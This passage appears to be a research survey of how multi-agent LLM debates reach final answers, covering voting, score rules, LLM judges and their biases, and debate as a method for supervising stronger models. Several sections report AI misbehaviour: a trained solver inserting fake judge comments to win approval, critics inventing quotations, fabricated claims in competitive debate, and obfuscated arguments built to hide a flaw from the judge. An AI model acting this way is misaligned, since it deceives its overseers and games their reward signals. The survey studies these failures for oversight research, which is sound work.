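Even with perfect calibration, adding up confidences isn't the best way to combine them. An agent that is 50% sure on a two-option question knows nothing, but it still adds half a vote. If the agents' errors are independent and neither option is more likely in advance, the most accurate weight for an agent with confidence $p$ is

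$$w = \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is zero at 50%. Suppose two agents are each 60% sure of A and a third is 80% sure of B. Simple addition favours A by 1.2 to 0.8. But the odds of B against A are $(0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.8) : (0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.2)$, or 0.128 to 0.072, so B is right with a probability of 64%. After a debate, this formula can go wrong too, because agents that have copied one another no longer make independent errors.

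### Scoring every round

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, object that a last-round vote ignores everything the agents answered earlier. Their system, Free-MAD, gives each answer a score that depends on who adopted it, kept it or dropped it:

- An opening answer earns 20 points.
- An agent that keeps its answer adds 20 points to it.
- An agent that switches adds 30 points to its new answer and takes 25 from its old one.

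The program divides all points by the number of the round, because Cui and colleagues expect later changes to owe more to conformity. The highest total wins, with a random choice if there is a tie. In the opening example, the scores are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Round 2 | +10 | +10 + 15 | −12.5 |
| Round 3 | +6.7 + 10 | +6.7 − 8.3 | 0 |
| Total | 46.7 | 43.3 | 7.5 |

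The plain count over all rounds was a tie, but agent 2's late switch decides it for A. Letting a switch decide the answer makes sense only if agents usually switch for good reasons. One version of Free-MAD therefore uses an "anti-conformity" prompt, which instructs agents to look for specific errors in the other responses and not to adopt an answer just because most agents hold it.

Cui and colleagues tested both prompts with both decision rules. An exchange here is one round of revision after the opening answers.

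| Prompt | Exchanges | Last-round majority | Score over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Anti-conformity | 1 | 55.7% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 62.7% | 69.2% |
| Anti-conformity | 2 | 62.5% | 70.4% |

The averages for two exchanges leave out two hard mathematics competitions, so they can't be compared with the averages for one exchange. The score added 6.5 to 8.7 points. The anti-conformity prompt alone made almost no difference under majority voting.

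These are large gains for a change in counting, and better handling of ties may explain many of them. Most of the benchmarks used four agents. With four agents, one exchange and two candidate answers, the scoring formula almost reduces to a simpler rule, which picks the last-round majority and breaks two-two ties in favor of the answer that had more support at the start. They differ only when all four agents start with the same answer and three of them then drop it, in which case the formula still picks the original answer.

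Ties were probably common because the panels combined two models of very different sizes, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues note that existing systems break ties at random or by taking the first answer. They didn't test a majority vote that uses the opening answers to break ties. Such a vote might do nearly as well as the full score.

A random fallback such as Mol-Debate's ignores how many agents gave each answer if it draws from the list of different answers rather than from the agents. In the opening example, picking an agent at random gives A two times in three, but picking from the list "A, B" gives A only half the time. Even a randomly picked agent's answer is, on average, exactly as accurate as the average agent's, so this fallback gains no accuracy from having several agents.

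### Replacing the count with a judge

Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*, compared a vote that weights every argument equally with a judge's decision, using a debate system called FORD. Two models first answer a multiple-choice question separately, each with a short argument. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, they take turns defending their answers or conceding, for up to six turns in most pairings. If neither concedes, the program counts the answer each argument supports, and the most common one wins.

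This count can't settle an unresolved debate on a two-option question. A debater that changes its answer agrees with the other one, which ends the debate, so a debate that reaches the limit has the same number of arguments on each side. Five of the seven datasets have only two options, so in their unresolved debates the vote gave no answer to compare with the judge's.

Xiong and colleagues then had GPT-4 read the debate and give the final answer. When the debaters were ChatGPT and Davinci-003, two OpenAI models of the time, average accuracy rose from 81.63% to 82.29%. With two versions of ChatGPT, it rose from 80.05% to 80.23%. We would expect small gains, because these debaters nearly always agreed by the end, which left few disputes to settle.

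GPT-4 was far better than either debater at some of these tasks, so Xiong and colleagues' results also show how working through a debate affects a strong model's accuracy. e-CARE tests causal reasoning, and PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge.

| GPT-4's role | e-CARE | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 85.96% | 95.21% |
| Debates with ChatGPT | 85.96% | 92.71% |
| Debates with ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | 84.78% | 86.02% |
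| Judges ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | 83.88% | 85.15% |

On PIQA, GPT-4 was ten points less accurate as a judge than when it answered the questions itself. Most of the loss came from questions that ChatGPT and Davinci-003 never debated, rather than from debates that misled GPT-4. On its own, ChatGPT was right on 80.74% of the questions and Davinci-003 on 76.88%. Both were right on 68.55%, so at least one was right on 80.74 + 76.88 − 68.55 = 89.07%. On the other 10.93%, both chose the same wrong option, so there was no debate to judge, and no judge could have scored above 89.07%.

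GPT-4 alone made mistakes on 4.79% of all questions, so the questions that it got right and both debaters got wrong must make up at least 10.93 − 4.79 = 6.14% of the total. That accounts for at least six of the ten points. On the questions that led to a debate, about a fifth of the total, the system was right 81% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge and 78% without it. GPT-4's own accuracy on those questions could have been anywhere from 77% to 100%, so we can't tell whether reading the debates helped or hurt it.

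If the judge is much stronger than the debaters and can answer the question itself, the system should give it the question directly. Restricting a judge to the debate makes more sense when the debaters have information it lacks, as when Khan and colleagues gave only the debaters access to the story. A designer who still wants a strong judge for ordinary questions could at least show it the cases in which the debaters agree, and let it propose an answer that neither debater gave.

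### Vote against judge on split debates

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. Its debaters, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered alone and then debated for two rounds. Of 1,754 debates, 686 ended with two agents against one. The lone agent was right in 175 of these (25.5%), but the rate varied a lot between datasets. It was 47% on CommonsenseQA and 14% on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to.

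GPT-4o then read the full record of each split debate and chose an answer. It overturned the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which lowered accuracy over all the questions by 1.37 points. A judge's reversals have to be right more than half the time to improve on the vote, and GPT-4o's were right 43% of the time.

Two problems weaken this result. A difference of 24 in 164 reversals isn't quite large enough to rule out chance. He and colleagues also counted a reversal as harmful whenever the lone agent was wrong, but on questions with several options, the majority may have been wrong too. Some of the 94 reversals counted as harmful may therefore have replaced one wrong answer with another, without lowering accuracy.

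He and colleagues got better results from a small statistical classifier, which correctly overturned 39 votes and wrongly overturned 9, a gain of 1.71 points. The classifier uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed position, whether the lone agent introduced new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplies eight of them, including scores for argument quality, but the classifier still gained 1.43 points without those eight.

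The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset using the same predictions that they then scored. With the best single threshold for all six datasets, the gain was 1.08 points. Most of the classifier's advantage over GPT-4o comes from overturning fewer votes (48, compared with 164 for GPT-4o).

A much larger experiment supports using a judge, though it tested independent answers instead of debates. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied several decision rules to the same 81,390 sets of eight responses to difficult questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, generated the responses and, as the judge, ranked them.

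| Decision rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random response | 42.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.8% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.0% |
| Votes weighted by the judge's ranking | 70.8–71.0% |

The combined rule gives each response a weight of $(k - i)^t$ and adds up the weights for each answer. Here $k$ is the number of responses, $i$ is the response's place in the judge's ranking, counting from 0, and $t$ sets how much the ranking matters. With $t = 0$, this is an ordinary vote. With $t = 2$ and eight responses, the judge's ranking can make an answer with little support win, but not if only one response gives it and the other seven agree on another answer. If the right answer appears only once, in first place, it loses by 64 points to 140. If it takes the top two places, it gets 64 + 49 = 113 points and wins against 91 for six copies of a wrong answer.

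The judge's advantage depended on how often the model got a question right. On questions where between 12.5% and 62.5% of all the model's responses were correct, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 7.9 points. Where more than 62.5% but not all were correct, the judge did 3.2 points worse than the vote, because the majority was usually right.

This probably explains much of the conflict with He and colleagues' result. In their debates the majority was usually right even when the agents split, so most reversals were likely to do harm. GPT-4o is also older and weaker than Ji and colleagues' judge.

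The judge's advantage over a vote also depends on the number of responses. With two responses, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 13.5 points, as expected, since a vote between two different answers picks at random. The advantage shrank as the sets grew, and with 14 or 16 responses there was no clear difference. Most debates have two to five agents, which is the range where a judge helps most.

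However, Ji and colleagues prompted the model to consider a different option each time it answered, which may have spread the votes more widely than usual. The responses also came from agents that had not read each other's answers. In a debate, agents may drop correct minority answers before a judge can choose them.

Ji and colleagues' test of discussion is consistent with this concern. Five agents answered 2,450 medical questions, read one another's responses and revised their own, and a judge then read both rounds. This system scored 42.2%, while a vote among five agents that never communicated scored 41.1%. The system with discussion used more than twice as many tokens. When the most common opening answer was wrong but another agent had the right one, the system still returned that wrong answer 73% of the time.

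The judge in the larger experiment also relied heavily on its own knowledge. Ji and colleagues took 713 sets in which the right answer was in the minority and measured how often the judge ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. It did so 68.4% of the time when it saw both the reasoning and the answers, and 65.4% when it saw only the answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the judge's apparent skill at weighing arguments is therefore its ability to answer the question itself, as it was with GPT-4 on PIQA.

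A judge can also choose well when an answer has almost no support. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for visual puzzles in which judges read each candidate's full reasoning. Using judges solved a net seven more puzzles than choosing the most common output, and in all seven the right answer was in the minority. In one puzzle, only one candidate was right. The judges identified that the candidates agreed on the main pattern and differed only on how to treat the edges, which the examples left open. Since the benchmark allows two guesses, they submitted one answer for each interpretation. A system that must return a single answer couldn't have done this.

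Another option is to give the judge a narrower task. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (He et al., 2026) describes AgentAuditor, which arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree and checks only the points of divergence that affect the answer. This is meant to stop an answer from winning merely because many agents repeat it. In the opening example, such an audit would compare the reasoning of agents 1 and 3 at the step where they diverge, and agent 2's vote for A would not count unless it came with a reason.

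Voting also requires agents to give matching answers, which is unlikely when there are many possibilities. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) uses the example of medical diagnosis with more than 100 possible diseases. Two agents choosing at random among 100 diseases would match only 1% of the time. Real agents match more often because they share evidence and training, but their votes can still be spread across so many answers that none has meaningful support. In the paper's diagnosis task, voting improved on the best single model by only 1.8 points. A judge can choose a diagnosis that only one agent gave, but it must be able to recognise the right one.

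## Why do judges decide split debates wrongly?

A judge may favour one side of a split debate for reasons unrelated to its answer, such as speaking last or writing more. Even a judge without these biases can decide wrongly if the debaters leave out the evidence that would settle the question, or if that evidence is too hard to find.

### Side, order, length and the judge's own model

Liang and colleagues counted which debater the judge chose in four sets of 200 debates:

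| Judge | Affirmative debater | Negative debater | Affirmative wins | Negative wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

When GPT-4 played the judge and both debaters, the judge chose the negative side nearly twice as often as the affirmative. With GPT-3.5, its lead of 104 to 87 could be chance. Liang and colleagues think this preference helps, because the affirmative debater tends to make mistakes on hard questions and the negative debater corrects them. The counts can't confirm this because they don't show which side was right. The negative debater also speaks second, so a judge that favoured the last speaker would produce the same pattern.

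In the mixed debates, GPT-4 as judge chose the GPT-4 debater 136 times when that debater was the negative side and 120 times when it was the affirmative. Liang and colleagues conclude that a judge prefers debaters built on its own model. But GPT-4 was also the stronger model, so an impartial judge should have chosen it more often too. Giving the same debates to a judge from a third company would help separate the two explanations, as would counting how often GPT-4 won with the worse answer. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters built on four models and saw no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own model higher.

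Liang and colleagues also varied the strength of the judge and the debaters separately. When the small model Vicuna-13B debated, the translations scored 79.9 on COMET with Vicuna as the judge and 80.4 with GPT-3.5 as the judge. When GPT-3.5 debated, the scores were 83.2 with Vicuna as the judge and 84.4 with GPT-3.5. Better debaters added three to four points and a better judge about one point or less, so strong debaters with a weak judge did better than weak debaters with a strong judge. A judge can only choose among the translations it receives, and if two are good, choosing the slightly worse one lowers the score only a little. The judge probably matters more on questions with one right answer, where choosing the wrong side makes the final answer wrong.

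Order effects are easier to isolate, because a researcher can show a judge the same arguments twice with the sides swapped. When Khan and colleagues did this, GPT-3.5 was the most easily swayed, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its decision while remaining more than 98% confident. People judging the same debates showed very little order effect. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that the verdicts of a newer judge, GPT-4o, on claims about Covid and climate also depended on who spoke first, while the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B was less sensitive. Judging every debate in both orders and averaging the results cancels a consistent preference for the first or second position, but requires twice as many judgments.

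Averaging doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer arguments. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo favoured the longer ones, so they imposed a word limit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn to exploit this preference. They trained a single model both to write solutions and to act as a critic, trying to convince a weaker judge that the solutions were wrong. Without a word limit, the critic wrote more and more, and soon won almost every debate.

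Similar tactics can sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain a logical fallacy or repeat an early impression. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range about 3 to 14), whether or not that side was accusing the culprit. The effect of any single tactic was too uncertain to establish. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary debates probably mislead people less.

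### Incentives to win and incentives to agree

Chen and colleagues identify a deeper problem than the judge's habits described above, which is that the debaters' incentives would cause trouble even for an ideal judge. Competitive debaters benefit only from winning the verdict, and consensus-seeking debaters benefit only from agreeing.

Let $X_0$ be the debaters' opening answers and reasons, and $M$ the messages they send during the debate. $R(Z)$ is the lowest error rate that an ideal judge can achieve using the information $Z$. Chen and colleagues' first proposition is

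$$V_{\text{cop}} = R(X_0),$$

where $V_{\text{cop}}$ is the ideal judge's error rate in the worst equilibrium of a competitive debate. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on by changing its own.) If the judge could be right 70% of the time from the opening answers, a competitive debate may leave it at 70%.

Judges decide split debates wrongly because a debater's reward depends only on the verdict, and the verdict depends only on what the judge reads. The most persuasive message is therefore the same whether the debater's answer is right or wrong, and the debater can send it either way, so the judge learns nothing from it about whether the answer is right. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages like this, which don't themselves affect the sender's reward.

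The proposition is only that this can happen. Chen and colleagues describe it as a worst case and consider it compatible with experiments in which competitive debate helped. The reasoning also fails if the truth limits what a debater can send. For example, in Khan and colleagues' debates, a program marked which quotations appeared in the story, and a false answer usually has fewer genuine passages to support it.

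The second proposition concerns debaters who must agree. If $\Phi(M)$ is the part of the messages on which both debaters agree, then

$$R(X_0, \Phi(M)) \ge R(X_0, M).$$

Discarding evidence never helps an ideal reasoner, so an ideal judge who sees only the points of agreement can't do better than one who sees the whole debate. It does worse if the missing disagreements would sometimes have reversed its decision. A real judge may lose track of a long record, so discarding part of it can help. This argument compares two versions of a debate, so it doesn't show that consensus-seeking debate is worse than no debate.

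Chen and colleagues propose collaborative debate as an alternative. Each debater's payoff is $I(Y; m_i \mid X_0, M^{t-1})$, which measures how much information its message $m_i$ adds about the correct answer $Y$, given what the judge has already read. A debater gains nothing by repeating a point or by bluffing in a way it would whatever the answer. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal judge makes no more errors under collaborative debate than under consensus-seeking debate, and no more under consensus-seeking debate than under competitive debate.

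This ranking partly comes from the definitions, though, which score competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two protocols by their best. No one can calculate the collaborative payoff without knowing the correct answer, so the working system instead prompts the debaters to supply evidence the other has missed, accept the other's correct points, look for weaknesses in their own claims and state how confident they are. A program checks their quotations.

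### Three protocols on error detection

Chen and colleagues tested the protocols on responses by an early version of GPT-4. The judge had to decide whether each response contained an error. The score, F2, combines precision (the share of reported errors that are real) with recall (the share of real errors reported) and gives recall more weight. The table shows averages over three tasks and ten runs.

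| Judge and first debater | Second debater | Better debater alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did far worse than a single model every time. Its results also depended heavily on which of the two models was the judge, while the results of collaborative debate hardly did. Chen and colleagues found many fabricated claims and much overconfidence in the competitive debates. Consensus-seeking debaters mostly repeated one another. When they started out divided, whether they settled on an answer had little to do with whether it was correct.

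The collaborative system skips the debate if the debaters agree at the start, while the competitive one debates every question. This explains only part of the gap. When the researchers let the competitive system skip the debate on those questions too, it improved but still did worse than the collaborative one on every pair.

The collaborative judge's high score partly reflects the choice of F2, which weights recall more heavily than precision. Chen and colleagues also published F1, which weights them equally, so both quantities can be calculated from the two scores. In a single run of the first pair on mathematics problems, the collaborative judge caught practically every error, but 36% of the responses it flagged were correct. The competitive judge caught 64% of the errors, and 33% of its flags were false alarms. Collaboration therefore made the judge much more likely to report errors but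 no better at telling which reports were justified. If 60% of the responses contained errors, a judge that flagged every response would score 88 on F2, close to the collaborative judge's 90.

Results on school mathematics with two small models are further evidence of the incentive problem. The accuracy of competitive debate fell from 88.4% with a budget of four model calls to 47.4% with eight, while collaborative debate stayed at about 90%. One of the two models, answering alone several times and taking a vote among its answers, scored 91.4% with eight calls. Collaborative prompts prevented this drop in accuracy, but on such an easy task they gave no reason to hold a debate.

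### Debate as a way to supervise stronger models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed competitive debate in 2018 for a different purpose, which was to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems would argue for opposite answers, and a person would pick the winner. Because the systems disagree by design, the judge always has to choose, as a judge does at extraction. The proposal depends on refuting a lie being easier than telling one convincingly.

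The best-known support for this idea comes from an experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which only the debaters could read the story. The table gives the judges' accuracy, including with consultancy. In consultancy, one model argues for a single answer, which is right half the time, and the judge can question the model.

| Help available to the judge | Language-model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
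| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate, because the case for the right answer improved more than the case for the wrong one, but lowered it in consultancy. If the debaters had been in Chen and colleagues' worst equilibrium, persuasiveness would not have favoured the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* provides related evidence, since its models argued most persuasively for positions they believed.

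The researchers then read every debate in which a human judge chose wrongly. The most common cause was that the debater who was right argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Many of these errors would have been hard for any judge to avoid.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when no text is hidden from the judge. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with judges of four different strengths. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat, because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and no one contradicts it. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see; on other tasks the advantage was small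 or absent. Even on the hidden-text tasks, letting the judge read the text worked better than debate.

Another test favours debate more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues let one debater argue for the answer it would have given anyway. When that answer was wrong, the judge was much better at rejecting it after a debate than after hearing the same model argue unopposed as a consultant. When the answer was right, the judge was slightly worse at accepting it after a debate. If the verdicts are used to train a model, the gain probably outweighs the loss, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

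### Why debate helps some judges and not others

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a reason for the mixed results. In the study, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, this one could see the whole problem. The researchers compared its verdicts with the ones it gave when the proposer defended the solution without a critic.

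The judge's score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points with three of the five pairs of models, although a simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7 points for one of those three. The critic made no difference with the other two pairs. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions that it had previously accepted.

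Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help the judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. As a judge, the open model gpt-oss-20B did not meet the second condition. Without a critic, it worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and otherwise mostly summarised what the two sides had said. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge nearly always kept checking.

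Both conditions failed together in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairs is also a small sample. A designer can still measure both conditions before deciding to use a debate. The first condition also fits the FORD experiment, in which GPT-4 knew more than the debaters it judged and had little to learn from them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied another source of error, the judge's prior beliefs. They chose unfamiliar scientific subjects and recruited people, about half of whom held a true general belief about the subject and half a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a claim about how governments regulated them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim.

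People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate, unlike consultancy, corrects mistaken beliefs. The difference is hard to interpret because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had merely confused people into guessing again, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. After the debate, 53 of 92 judges were correct, which is not quite enough to rule out guessing.

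Another group in the same study, who read a debate before discussing it with others, provides better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, and confusion can't explain a rise that starts from 52%. The rise wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the two groups together make it likely that debate helped people somewhat.

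Debate helped language models less consistently. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also told some judges to hold a false general belief. With such a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, even though it had heard the correct side argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% under the same kind of instruction. Both remained far below chance, which suggests that a model judge's strong prior belief can outweigh a good argument.

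### When debaters learn to win

All of these experiments used models without further training. Irving and his co-authors intended debate as a training method in which a model learns from the judge's verdicts, and such training gives debaters many chances to find a judge's weaknesses.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, who trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with approval from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge, and by late in training almost every solution contained them. The judge's approval rose while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic limited to 150 words or fewer, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key provided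 the reward. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't have to guess when to stop training.

When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic learned to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference with untrained debaters.

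A judge can also be too hard to persuade. In a separate test, researchers trained one critic to label solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do accurately. They trained another to convince the judge of the right label, and it improved only slowly. A debater may therefore lose even when it can identify the correct answer and argues for it honestly.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the debates described so far, a careful judge could often have found the mistake. Beth Barnes described a harder case, the obfuscated argument, in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater presents a long argument with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can find. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong.

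The problem is most serious for the stricter form of debate that Irving and his co-authors proposed. The debaters divide a large claim into smaller ones, then keep dividing the one they dispute until it is simple enough for a person to check. The judge rules only on that last claim. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is false. If the honest debater doesn't know which one, it has to pick a step to challenge at random. It then has a 99% chance of picking a sound step, in which case the judge wrongly accepts the argument.

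Rejecting every long argument with no visible flaw wouldn't solve this, since the judge would also reject correct ones. A sound proof and an obfuscated one may look the same to everyone involved.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which changes what the honest opponent has to do. It works as follows:

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims that together support it.
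2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debaters repeat the process on that claim, until they reach one that the judge can check.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, it can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. If errors were independent, the chance that all the steps are true would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. To defend the argument, the prover has to show that some estimate is wrong, but if it can't locate the flaw either, it has no way to choose which estimate to challenge.

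The same method could defeat an honest prover. An estimator could assign 99% to each step of a sound 100-step proof, which would reduce its conclusion to 37%. The prover would have to show that a step deserves 100% instead of 99%, which is very hard. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore assume stability, meaning that the honest prover can find an argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates change slightly. A long chain in which every step is essential doesn't meet this condition, but three independent reasons do if each is sufficient alone and 90% likely to hold. Together they make the conclusion 99.9% likely, and lowering each to 89% still leaves it at about 99.9%. It is still an open question whether most true answers to hard questions have a stable argument.

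Besides stability, the guarantee requires the estimator to have computing power comparable to the prover's. Otherwise the prover could detect errors in the estimates that the estimator could not have avoided. The judge must also be right about the smallest claims, so a judge who favours long or confident answers could still make the result wrong at the last step. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out that the guarantees of debate theory in general apply only once training has brought the debaters to their best strategies, so a designer who merely prompts two existing models to play prover and estimator doesn't get them.

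## What does persistent disagreement reveal?

If two debaters still give different answers at the round limit, at least one of them is wrong, unless the question has more than one defensible answer. A vote or a judge's decision can determine the final answer without explaining why the debaters disagreed. The reason matters because a remedy that works for one cause may be useless for another. For example, more evidence won't settle a dispute over values.

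| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | One fact-checker has read that a police chief has died, and the other has only an older article | Give both debaters the same documents |
| Faulty reasoning step | In the circle puzzle, one debater leaves out the extra revolution for the trip around B | Find the first step where the debaters differ, check it, and let both continue from the corrected version |
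| Ambiguous question | Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which could mean twice or three times as old | Write out each meaning as a separate question and put both to each debater |
| Difference of values | Two moderators agree that a post is insulting but not threatening, and one removes it to prevent harm while the other keeps it to protect free speech | Ask both to decide by the same stated priorities |
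| Artefact of prompts or sampling | Two copies of one model disagree because the prompt tells one of them to | Rerun the debate with new samples, roles and speaking order |

The first example is based on a case in *Tool-MAD* (2026), a fact-checking system whose debaters use different search tools. One search found that the police chief of Fort Myers had recently died, which contradicted a claim that the benchmark's older answer key marked as supported. The case also shows that causes of disagreement can overlap. If both debaters read the news and still disagree, they may be judging the claim as of different dates, in which case the cause is ambiguity.

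### When should two debaters agree?

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational agents cannot "agree to disagree" about the probability of an event if three conditions hold:

- They have a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence.
- They update those probabilities by Bayes' rule.
- Their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge. As *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) explains, this means that Alice knows Bob's probability, Bob knows Alice's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

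To prove this, let $C$ be the set of possibilities that Alice and Bob commonly know to contain the truth. Alice's evidence divides $C$ into cases, and since her probability for the event $E$ is common knowledge, it is the same number, $q_A$, in every case. Averaging over the cases gives $P(E \mid C) = q_A$. The same argument for Bob gives $P(E \mid C) = q_B$, so $q_A = q_B$.

Alice and Bob don't need to show each other their evidence to reach this point. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 4 at random, and Alice and Bob have to estimate the chance that it is 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in the lower or the upper half, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. The number drawn is 1.

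1. Alice says 50%, as she would for either half.
2. Bob says 33%, so Alice can infer that the number isn't 4.
3. Alice says 50% again. If she had been choosing between 3 and 4, she would now say 0%, so Bob can infer that the number is 1 or 2.
4. Bob says 50%.

They now agree on 50%, the best estimate their combined evidence allows, although the number is in fact 1. The theorem guarantees that they will agree, but not that their shared estimate will be close to the truth.

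Language models meet none of the three conditions. Models from different companies learn from different data, so they don't share a prior. Enough shared evidence could make up for this, but a debate lasts only a few rounds. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, under which two Bayesian agents who see the same infinite sequence of evidence eventually make the same predictions, as long as neither starts out dogmatic.

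Copies of one model come closer to having a common prior, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. *TRACE* (2026) calls the application of Aumann's theorem to debates between language models "a modeling assumption, not a theorem". It also gives a formula for how much a majority vote among $n$ agents is worth when their errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}.$$

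With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are worth only about 1.7 independent ones.

Models also don't update by Bayes' rule. They may defer to the previous speaker, or keep an answer because their prompt tells them to. Their probabilities don't become common knowledge either, because most debaters exchange answers and arguments rather than probabilities, and the confidence they do state is often inaccurate.

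Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show how much agents can lose by exchanging only answers. In their model, three hidden numbers, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the probability that the correct answer is "yes" is

$$p = 0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1 b_2 + 0.10\,b_1 b_2 b_3.$$

Alice sees $b_1$ and $b_3$, and Bob sees $b_2$. Suppose the numbers are $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, so that $p = 0.45$ and "no" is the better answer.

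| Speaker | Probability of "yes" if they exchange probabilities | Answer if they exchange only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | Yes |
| Bob | 0.55 | Yes |
| Alice | 0.45 | Yes |

When Bob says 0.55, Alice can infer that $b_2$ is $-1$, because he would have said 0.85 otherwise. When he says only "yes", she learns nothing, because he would have said "yes" either way. The agents then agree on the worse answer throughout, which happens for a quarter of the possible combinations.

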